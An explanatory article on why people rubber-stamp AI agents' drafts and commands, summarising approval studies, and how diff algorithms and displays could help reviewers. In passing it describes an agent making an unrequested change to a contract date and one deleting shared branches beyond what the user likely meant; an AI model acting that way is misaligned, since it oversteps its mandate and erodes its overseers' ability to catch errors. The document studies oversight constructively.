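# Showing reviewers what changed in AI-generated drafts before they approve them

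## Why people stop reading what they approve

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps and change files or documents themselves. Often a person must approve each new version of a report, plan or program they write before it goes into use. A diff shows what was added, removed or changed between two versions of a text. Programmers have used diffs to review one another's code for decades, and diffs could also spare people who check an agent's work from rereading everything. How much they can help depends on why reviewers stop reading.

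Suppose an agent updates a 2,000-word report for a manager every week. It starts from last week's version, fills in new sales figures, and updates the sections on late orders and suppliers. The manager then approves the report before it goes to the directors. In the first week, the manager reads every line and corrects two numbers. The manager makes one correction in the second week and none in the next three. By the sixth week, the manager glances at the headline figures, scrolls to the bottom and approves. In that version, the agent has also rephrased the paragraph on suppliers and changed the end date of a contract from March to May. This is an unrequested change, and the new sentence reads well.

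The manager's sixth approval is a passive approval, which means approving an output without examining it closely enough to notice a serious error. The approval would have been just as passive if the agent had left the contract date alone, because the term describes how closely the reviewer checks the output.

### Four causes of passive approval

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, suggests four explanations for why reviewers only glance at drafts by week six: habituation, automation bias, the rarity of errors, and the effort of rereading mostly familiar text. These can occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

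Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring. The standard definition, which *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* applies to computer interfaces, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. In the classic description, Thompson and Spencer's *Characteristics of Habituation* (1966), the response falls with repetition, usually along a negative exponential curve, and tends to recover if the signal stops. On such a curve, each repetition removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining response, so most of the loss comes early. People's responses to computer messages seem to follow this pattern. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

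Thompson and Spencer also note that habituation is faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A weekly report is infrequent, and the response can recover between reports, so habituation is probably a smaller part of the manager's trouble than it is for someone who faces the same small dialogue box every few minutes. It may still build up, because Thompson and Spencer also describe the response fading faster after each round of repetition and recovery.

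Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In the classic experiment, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse on a simulated flight task than people without one (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). In an experiment of this kind described in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

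The aid did not report 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of those instructions on average, which are commission errors. The manager who lets the wrong contract date through makes a commission error. Failing to notice that the agent has left out a delayed order would be an omission error.

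The students relied on the aid even though they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. This is awkward for anyone who supervises an agent, because the same tool can raise the average quality of the work and make a person less likely to catch its mistakes.

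Telling people to be careful has mostly failed to prevent automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, suggests that training can help somewhat. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. Neither a strict instruction to verify everything nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each directive had a measurable effect on either kind of error.

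People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, whether or not a machine did the work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same weakness and that most attempts to remove it have failed. One explanation they discuss is that people who seldom find anything inspect less of each image before deciding that nothing is there. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) instead attributes many of the misses to hasty responses that people can correct if they have the chance.

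Five weeks of experience would encourage the manager to stop looking early too. But a wrong date in a report can't be recognized by its appearance the way a knife in an X-ray can, so the size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to how many errors a reader of documents would miss.

Finally, rereading takes time and yields little. At 250 words a minute, the whole report takes eight minutes. If 150 of its words are new, those take 36 seconds, and the manager spends more than seven minutes on sentences from last week. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne tracked the eyes of people skimming under time pressure. They suggest that people read on until the rate at which they gain information drops below a threshold, then skip to the next section. This works rather well for ordinary skimming, and the readers did direct their attention to the most important information.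 It works badly on the manager's report, because the paragraph on suppliers opens with two familiar sentences. The manager learns nothing new from them and skips ahead just before the altered date.

Evidence suggests that familiarity with a text makes its errors easier to find. Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, examined whether knowing a passage affects a person's ability to see visual errors when rereading it. In a follow-up that removed a possible flaw in those experiments, Levy and Begin found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. Their participants were proofreading, so they had a reason to look at every line. Familiarity does not seem to make people miss errors when they do read, but it takes away their reason to start reading.

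Changing the example shows that the four causes are distinct. If a trusted human assistant wrote the report, automation bias would no longer apply, but the other three causes would. If the report covered a new subject every week, there would be little familiar text to reread, though errors might be just as rare. If the agent made a mistake in every report, errors would no longer be rare. A month without reports should weaken habituation without changing the agent's error rate.

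### Noticing a change from memory

Even a manager who reads the sixth report from start to finish may miss the altered date, because the sentence containing it looks correct. To notice the change, the manager has to know what the sentence said last week.

People are poor at this even over much shorter intervals. Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change between two views. *Change blindness* (Simons and Rensink, 2005), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which half the viewers did not notice when two cowboys in a photograph exchanged heads during an eye movement. Many people also fail to notice when a different person replaces the one they are talking to in the middle of a real conversation. Most people firmly believe they would spot changes of this size, so the manager's own confidence is not much of a guide.

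The experiments in *To see or not to see* (1997) help explain why. Viewers saw an original picture alternate with a modified one, with a brief blank between them. Even large changes were extremely difficult to identify, though they were repeated over and over. A verbal cue made the search much faster, so poor visibility was not the obstacle. Normally a change produces a flicker of motion that draws the eye to it. The blank hides that signal, so the viewer must attend to each part of the picture, remember it and compare it with the next picture.

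Two versions of a report read a week apart produce no motion signal. To notice that "March" has become "May", the manager must have taken in "March" last week, still remember it, recall it on reaching "May", and compare the two. If any of these steps fails, the change goes unnoticed. Simons and Rensink distinguish seeing a change happen from realising later that something is different, which involves comparing the present view with long-term memory. The picture experiments mostly concern gaps of a fraction of a second, so they do not measure how often someone would miss an altered sentence after seven days, but they make it hard to believe that a reviewer can safely rely on memory.

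Simons and Rensink give an example that bears directly on diffs. In a photograph, a building gradually disappears over 12 seconds, and many observers don't notice. When they look at the initial picture again, they realise that the building is missing. They had retained some information about it but needed the old view to use it. Simons and Rensink therefore warn against concluding from change blindness that people store nothing of what they saw, since a viewer may hold a fairly complete record and never compare it with the new view.

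### How a diff might help

A diff shortens the reading. If the agent changed 150 words, the manager can read those words and a few lines around them in a minute or two. Of the four causes, a diff most directly addresses the time it takes to reread a report. The benefit shrinks as the agent rewrites more, and if the agent rephrases every paragraph each week, the diff will be as long as the report.

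A diff also shows reviewers what changed, so they don't have to rely on memory. It compares the new version with an earlier one, called the baseline. If the baseline is last week's report, the manager sees "March" crossed out beside "May" and need not have remembered either. This counters change blindness, which can make even careful readers miss changes. It does little about the causes of passive approval, except that a proper check takes less effort when the manager no longer has to open the old file and search it.

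The third benefit of a diff is that it shows the manager where to look, which helps only partly with the rarity of errors. A wrong date is easier to find among 150 marked words than among 2,000, and someone inclined to stop early has less left to skip. But if only one report in fifty contains a serious error, only one diff in fifty does too, and the manager will still open week after week of diffs with nothing wrong in them. The marks might slow habituation for a while because they fall in different places each week, but coloured marks that appear every Monday are also a recurring signal, and the manager could get used to them too.

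Automation bias is the one cause that a diff does not address. A manager who accepts the agent's new sentence because the agent is usually right can accept it just as easily when it is highlighted in green. With a diff, a manager who gets used to the marks may even stop reading unmarked text, including a sentence that was true last week but is false now. Students in Skitka's experiment similarly missed events that the aid did not announce.

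A manager can glance at a diff and approve it, just as they can with a report. Extra displays can also compete for attention. In the air-warfare simulation in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, a running list of changes made operators worse at detecting them when they had other tasks to do.

### Approving a draft and approving a command

The manager in the example approves an artefact, which is a draft, plan or code change that exists as a file and stays the same while someone reviews it. Another artefact is a pull request, a set of code changes a programmer submits for review before it joins the main program. People who work with agents also approve actions, such as a command that deletes files or sends a message. A request to allow or refuse one such action is called an approval prompt.

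Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for both kinds of approval. By default it prompts the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, and users accept 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic built auto mode to reduce the number of prompts, and the mode treats artefacts and actions differently. The agent may edit files inside the project without a check at the time, because people can review those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. An automatic classifier checks operating system commands before they run, unless a standing rule already allows them.

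A diff works for the edits but not for the commands. An edited file has an earlier version to compare against, and often someone can restore it. A command usually has no earlier version, and the danger lies in what it does and what it affects. Anthropic describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user needed to know which branches would disappear and whether anyone could get them back, which a comparison with the previous command would not have shown.

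One task can involve both an artefact and an action. The weekly report is an artefact, and sending it to the directors is an action. A diff of the report does not show that the agent has added a customer to the mailing list. A script is a harder case because it is a file until someone runs it. A diff will show every line the agent added, but the reviewer must still work out what those lines will do. Anthropic's classifier examines a script's contents when the agent tries to run it, even if the agent has just written the file.

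## How often AI output is approved without a real check

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment on whether people check what an agent asks them to approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment created only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

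Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this drop, but some of it could also come from differences in which testers got that far, since people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

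The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the result. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The prompts also showed commands rather than diffs, so testers had to work out what a line of code would do without an earlier version to compare it with. The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many managers would catch an altered date in a report.

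Anthropic was also justifying a product change. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode, with the classifier replacing most approval prompts. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people review commands poorly. It also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 refusals of the dangerous command might have come from testers who hadn't noticed the danger. Still, even if developers at work were three times as likely as these testers to refuse the dangerous command, most of them would have approved it.

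Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it covers people's actual projects.

### What a high approval rate means

According to the same announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. The company argues that such a high rate suggests many people click reflexively, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which weakens the argument considerably.

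Approval rates alone don't show how carefully people review commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and catches every dangerous command, while someone who never looks approves 100% and catches none. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the company's classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Judged by approval rate alone, it would seem more careless than the users, yet it stopped far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

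The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nobody approves or refuses those commands, so the approval rate could understate how much runs without a check.

Some people who stop answering prompts watch the agent instead. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports usage data from Anthropic in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, but The Decoder's *AI agents are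 thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same users don't intervene much more often. Unlike an approval, an interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and only 3% of requests for a single action, which suggests that they do not accept everything put in front of them. The difference does not show that they read plans more carefully, because a reviewer who read everything perfectly would produce the same figures if 39% of plans and 3% of commands contained something the user wanted changed. Rejecting a plan may also be a way of asking for another draft before work begins, whereas refusing a command interrupts work the user has already requested. Neither percentage measures how many bad plans or commands users approved. A plan is closer to the manager's report than a command is,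 so the 39% is mildly encouraging for people who review drafts.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

People can review one kind of output carefully and approve another without close review in the same piece of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered a question about reviewing code, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Yet 64 of those 105 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among the less careful reviewers (65 of 97, or 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

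The survey asked about seven types of action, and one was enough to count toward the 61%. The share for any single type was lower, ranging across all respondents from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may not remember how closely they looked.

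Of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more casually.

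Developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve four of the seven types of action without a real check, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but a code diff doesn't show what a command will do. Conscientious developers may both inspect diffs and check actions more carefully. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

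Half the surveyed developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 51% said one reason they step in is that the agent has changed more than they asked for. Developers evidently notice some of these unrequested changes, but a survey cannot measure how many they miss.

### Doctors and drafted replies

In the clearest test with written drafts, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency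 as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how 20 doctors handled four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five doctors flagged the reply about a child, and only one addressed all four errors. Surveyed afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

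Biro and colleagues suggest that attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were sound, but that can be only part of the explanation. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, whereas the visual-search experiments found so many misses when only one image in a hundred contained a target. The doctors also had little time to get bored while reviewing 18 drafts. Automation bias is a better explanation, especially for the two replies that overlooked an emergency. To catch those, the doctor had to diagnose the patient from the original message and then notice what the draft had left out. A diff would not have helped, because a first reply to a patient has no earlier version.

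In this small simulation, qualified people who had the patient's message in front of them and could edit the draft sent most of the faulty replies with the error still in them. Because no group of doctors wrote replies from scratch, the simulation does not establish how many of these errors came from having a draft. A busy doctor might miss the child's condition without one.

### Evidence that people do check

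Other medical evidence is more favourable, and suggests that people can check machine output well when errors are common and correcting them is their job. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts they were offered and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations in which the AI drafts were often too long or included irrelevant details. Such drafts give doctors an obvious reason to keep reading. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by these tools from 63.6% to 7.8%.

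Software developers say they are harder on AI-written code than on their colleagues' work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about both. About 65% had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, while 19% would block a human-written one. These answers describe intentions, however, and in an experiment with 385 developers that Rahman and colleagues summarise, labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on whether people accepted it.

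*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Conversations in which people reviewed agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments rather than 1.76. This is weak evidence of closer scrutiny, because the difference is small and the agents' own replies account for some of the length. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request and then said it could not create one. Reviewers' remarks led to a related code change, without further exchanges with an agent, in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code and 17.5% of those about agent-written code. The data include only conversations in which somebody commented, so they leave out people who approved a pull request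 without commenting.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for passive approval by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests over seven months. A review on GitHub can approve a change, ask for revisions or only comment. The share of reviews that approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

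Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because people who had learned to trust good code would approve more often but inspect it just as closely. But comments do not measure how closely reviewers inspect code. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, however carefully they read, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The team did find that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more than the date, which is some evidence that steadily improving agents are not the whole explanation. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

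Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Yet in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written code is 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code; if not, it gets less. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that people's comments on AI-written pull requests are frequently instructions to the agent. Such a comment may be recorded as a review even if the commenter never evaluated the code.

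### What practitioners say about polished drafts

Agarwal and colleagues also used a language model to help sort 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review. Many of the writers describe passive approval in themselves or their colleagues. One says that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another that senior programmers are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". A third thinks that an engineer who has to review 200 AI-written pull requests in a few weeks is skimming them.

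The explanation is plausible because clumsy writing in a colleague's work is often a sign of hasty thinking, and a reviewer can slow down there. An agent writes mistaken passages as smoothly as correct ones, so reviewers lose that sign. The manager's wrong contract date, for example, was in a sentence that read well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

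Some people become more sceptical instead. One writer treats agents' code as the work of an overconfident beginner and reads "every line like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues propose that such scepticism can offset the effect of polish, but they present both the effect and the offset as hypotheses to be tested. Their material over-represents people with strong opinions, includes companies that sell review tools, and may itself be partly AI-written. It is good evidence that reviewers recognise the problem, but it doesn't reliably show how common the problem is.

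### Which measures to trust

These studies measure attention in different ways, some more trustworthy than others. The best measure is detection rate, the share of real or planted errors that reviewers catch, because it measures what a check is supposed to achieve. It requires errors that somebody already knows about, which is why the strongest results here come from experiments. It also requires a large sample and a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on Anthropic's 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. When five doctors out of 20 flag an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. A manager who sees a few serious errors a year would wait a long time for a usable figure unless someone planted errors.

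Reading time comes next, mainly because a very short time shows that the reviewer didn't read the whole report. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word report takes eight minutes to read, so nobody reads it in 20 seconds. Someone could read 80 changed words in that time, so if the reviewer saw a diff, reading time should be compared with the length of the changes and their context. Long times are much less informative, because the report may have been open behind another window. Eye-tracking can show whether someone was reading, but ordinary records can't. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, but the pull requests were probably just waiting for most of that time.

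Edits are a weaker sign of a real check, because an edit may show only that the reviewer read the words they changed. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, while at most nine sent the draft unedited. So for every error, at least four doctors changed something in the reply but left the dangerous part in. The amount of editing also depends on the draft's quality, since a careful reader makes no edits to a faultless one, and on what people believe about the author. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, by Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), researchers prepared abstracts of scientific papers for submission. They edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones when nobody told them the source, but the amounts converged when they knew it.

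Approval rate is the least useful measure because it depends at least as much on the quality of the agent's work as on the reviewer. It becomes informative once someone knows how often the agent is wrong. If an independent audit finds serious errors in 10% of an agent's drafts, a person who approves 99% of the drafts unchanged must be approving at least nine of every ten faulty ones. But whoever ran that audit has a list of known errors and could directly measure what share of them the reviewer caught.

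## How software works out and displays what changed

A diff program compares two saved versions of a text. It doesn't need a record of the edits or the agent's account of them, so it shows unrequested changes even if the agent doesn't mention them. But it has to infer the edits from the two versions, and it can get them wrong.

### Finding what two versions share

The standard method starts by splitting both versions into units, such as lines or words. The program then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of units that appears in both versions in the same order, with or without gaps. It marks the remaining units in the old version as deleted and those in the new version as inserted.

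Suppose each letter stands for a paragraph, and an agent turns A B C D E into A C D X E. The longest common subsequence is A C D E, so the program marks B as deleted and X as inserted. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gives the size of the diff as

D = N + M − 2L

where N and M are the numbers of units in the old and new versions, L is the length of the common subsequence, and D is the number of deletions and insertions. The formula holds because the program deletes N − L units and inserts M − L. In the example, D = 5 + 5 − 2 × 4 = 2. Since N and M are fixed, the longest common subsequence always gives the shortest diff.

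Two versions of a text can have more than one shortest diff. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) gives the example of A B becoming B A. The program can keep A and mark B as deleted and reinserted, or keep B and do the same to A. Both diffs turn the old version into the new one, but a reviewer can't tell from either which paragraph the agent moved.

### Fast diffs and readable diffs

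A simple program compares every unit of the old version with every unit of the new one. For two files of 2,000 lines, that means four million comparisons. Myers found a method that makes far fewer comparisons when the versions are similar.

Each possible diff corresponds to a path from the top left corner to the bottom right of a grid, with the old version along the top and the new version down the side. A step to the right deletes a unit of text, a step down inserts one, and a diagonal step keeps a unit that both versions share. The shortest diff is the path with the fewest insertions and deletions in total.

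Myers's algorithm first keeps items for as long as they match. It then tries paths with one insertion or deletion, then two, and so on, again keeping items for as long as they match after each edit. On each diagonal of the grid, it stores only the path that has got furthest. In the example, the algorithm keeps A and stops because B and C differ. Deleting B lets it keep C and D. Inserting X lets it keep E and reach the corner, so the minimum number of edits, D, is 2.

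The work grows at most in proportion to (N + M) × D, where N and M are the numbers of lines in the two files and D is the total number of deletions and insertions. For two 2,000-line files that differ by ten deletions and insertions, this is about 40,000, so the method suits small revisions. The advantage disappears when the files have little in common.

Most code review tools, including GitHub's, still compare lines with Myers's algorithm, according to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024). The algorithm is also the default in Git, the version control program that over 90% of developers use. Git's documentation lists three alternatives, including one called histogram.

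Histogram can give a more readable diff because it does not aim for the shortest one. Code is full of blank lines and lone closing braces. When someone replaces one function with another, Myers's algorithm may match these trivial lines and interleave the old and new functions around them. Histogram counts how often each line occurs in the old file. It then finds a block of lines that both files share, favouring blocks that are long or contain a rare line, and repeats the search above and below that block. A rare line, such as the one that names a function, is more likely than a brace to mark the same place in both versions. As a result, the reader tends to see one whole block removed and another added.

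Glodny compared the algorithms on 163,974 diffs from Git's own history. Histogram's diffs were longer than necessary in 1.7% of cases, and those were about 5% too long on average. He found histogram's diffs very readable in many cases but calls this a subjective judgement. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto compared diffs by hand in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) and also recommend histogram for showing code changes. Neither study measured whether reviewers understood the changes better.

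Both algorithms handle some changes badly. In an example from *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (Yagi and Hayashi, 2024), a programmer deleted two functions and added comments to the remaining ones. Myers's algorithm matched the new comments with old ones from the deleted functions, and the histogram algorithm didn't produce a clear diff either. The paper proposes letting people click on a wrong match; the program then removes that step from the grid and searches again. In a simulation on 23 projects, fewer than four clicks could repair 92% of the poor diffs, provided the user always made the best choice. Making that choice requires knowing what the author did, and a person reviewing an agent's draft usually doesn't know.

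### Lines, sentences or words

The unit of comparison often affects the display more than the algorithm does. Suppose the manager's report contains the sentence "The contract with Hale ends in March and renews automatically", and the agent changes "March" to "May". The sentence is in an 80-word paragraph, which the file stores as a single line.

| Unit | Marked as deleted | Marked as inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
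| Line | The whole paragraph | The whole paragraph, now with "May" |
| Sentence | The contract with Hale ends in March and renews automatically. | The contract with Hale ends in May and renews automatically. |
| Word | March | May |
| Character | rch | y |

D is 2 whether the diff compares lines, sentences or words, but the manager has to read 160 marked words in the line diff, 20 in the sentence diff and 2 in the word diff. D counts units regardless of their length, so it measures reading effort only when the units are about the same size.

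Git compares text line by line by default, which makes its default display a poor fit for prose. It can also compare word by word, but it separates words only at spaces, so "March" and "March," count as different words, and moving a comma looks like as large a change as a new date.

Word-by-word marking can be hard to read when a sentence has changed a lot. Suppose the agent rewrites the sentence as "Hale's contract runs until May, when it renews automatically." Only "contract", "renews" and "automatically." remain from the original, so a word diff marks 13 words scattered around those three. The manager would find it easier to read the old sentence above the new one. A program can offer both displays by matching sentences first and marking individual words only where most of the sentence is unchanged.

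### Moved and reworded text

The standard method cannot represent a move. If an agent turns the paragraphs P Q R into Q R P, the longest common subsequence is Q R, and the program marks P as deleted at the top and inserted at the bottom. If P has 300 words, the manager sees 600 marked words, although none of the text is new.

A move can also hide a real change. If the agent altered the contract date while moving P, the display would look almost the same, with one block crossed out and another added further down. To find the new date, the manager would have to compare the two blocks themselves, which is the work a diff is meant to save them.

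Histogram sometimes handles moves much worse than Myers's algorithm does. Glodny constructed a file in which moving one line from the top to the bottom made histogram mark all the other lines as changed, and he saw similar behaviour in real code. The moved line in his example was the only one that occurred just once, so histogram matched it and left the rest unmatched. Reports rarely repeat whole paragraphs, so this exact failure is less likely in prose.

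If the agent rewords every sentence and the program compares the reports sentence by sentence, it finds no matches and L is zero. The diff then contains both reports in full, so reading it takes about twice as long as reading the new report alone.

The diff stops saving time well before that point. When both versions have N units, D is 2N − 2L, which is greater than N when fewer than half the units are kept. Someone who reads every deletion and insertion then has more to read than the new version contains. The old wording is still useful for checking a particular fact, but the marks no longer help the manager find the altered date, because everything around it is marked too.

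### Comparing the structure of code

Programs can detect some moves in code by comparing its structure. They first turn each version into a syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts, such as statements within a function and names and values within a statement. They then match the parts of the two trees and can report that a function moved or a value changed, where a line diff would show only deletions and insertions.

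The matching is difficult, and mistakes can mislead reviewers. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite a comparison of three syntax-tree tools in which each made inaccurate matches in at least a fifth of file revisions. They also describe a programmer who replaced two copies of the same code with a shared function. One of the tools, GumTree, can match each part with only one counterpart. It paired one old copy with the new function and the other with unrelated code, which obscured the purpose of the change.

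A shorter list of changes can misrepresent what the programmer did, though developers of such tools have often assumed it is easier to understand. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis give real examples of this problem. Their tool first looks for refactorings, which are reorganisations of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, and uses them to help match the old code to the new. It was considerably more accurate than earlier tools on a set of 988 code changes, especially those that involved refactoring.

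*RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that adds a button to GitHub's diff wherever it detects a refactoring. For a function that has moved, the button opens a window that shows the old and new copies side by side and marks only the lines that differ. Eight professional developers used the tool at work for three months on four projects.

For moved code, the median number of lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2. For extracted code, where a programmer turns part of a function into a separate one, the median fell from 113 to 55. The number fell proportionally more for moves because a moved function is often nearly identical to the original, while an extraction also changes the function the code came from.

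These figures describe the length of the displays. Brito and Valente use line counts as a stand-in for mental effort, which they acknowledge they did not measure. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether RAID helped anyone review faster or catch more errors. All eight developers considered RAID an improvement on GitHub's diff, though they opened its window for only 29% of the moved functions.

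RAID also reported some refactorings that had not happened. Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions by hand and found that 13.2% were false. This mistake is more serious than a long diff, because a reviewer who believes code has only moved has a reason to skip it.

Similar methods could help with reports, which have sections, paragraphs and sentences in place of functions and statements. Git already detects renamed files by calculating how similar the changed files are. A program could score paragraphs the same way, label a close match as a move, and mark the words that differ. It would need to show those words prominently, since two 300-word paragraphs that differ only in a date would still be a close match.

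### Ways of displaying a diff

Software can display the same diff in very different ways. Inline markup keeps the text in one column, crosses out deletions and colours insertions. This works well for a few short changes, but when there are many, the reader has to skip over deleted words to follow the new sentence.

A side-by-side view puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right. Both remain readable, which helps when the agent has rewritten whole sentences, but the view needs more width and the reader has to look back and forth to compare them. Code review tools usually offer both side-by-side and inline views, and show each hunk (a contiguous block of changes) with a few unchanged lines around it.

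Margin balloons keep the new text clean by putting deleted or replaced words beside it, but they run out of room when one paragraph contains many changes. A summary view leaves out the wording and reports how much changed in each section, for example "40 words added, 12 removed". This can help a manager decide where to start, but a corrected spelling and a wrong contract date would both appear as "one word added, one removed".

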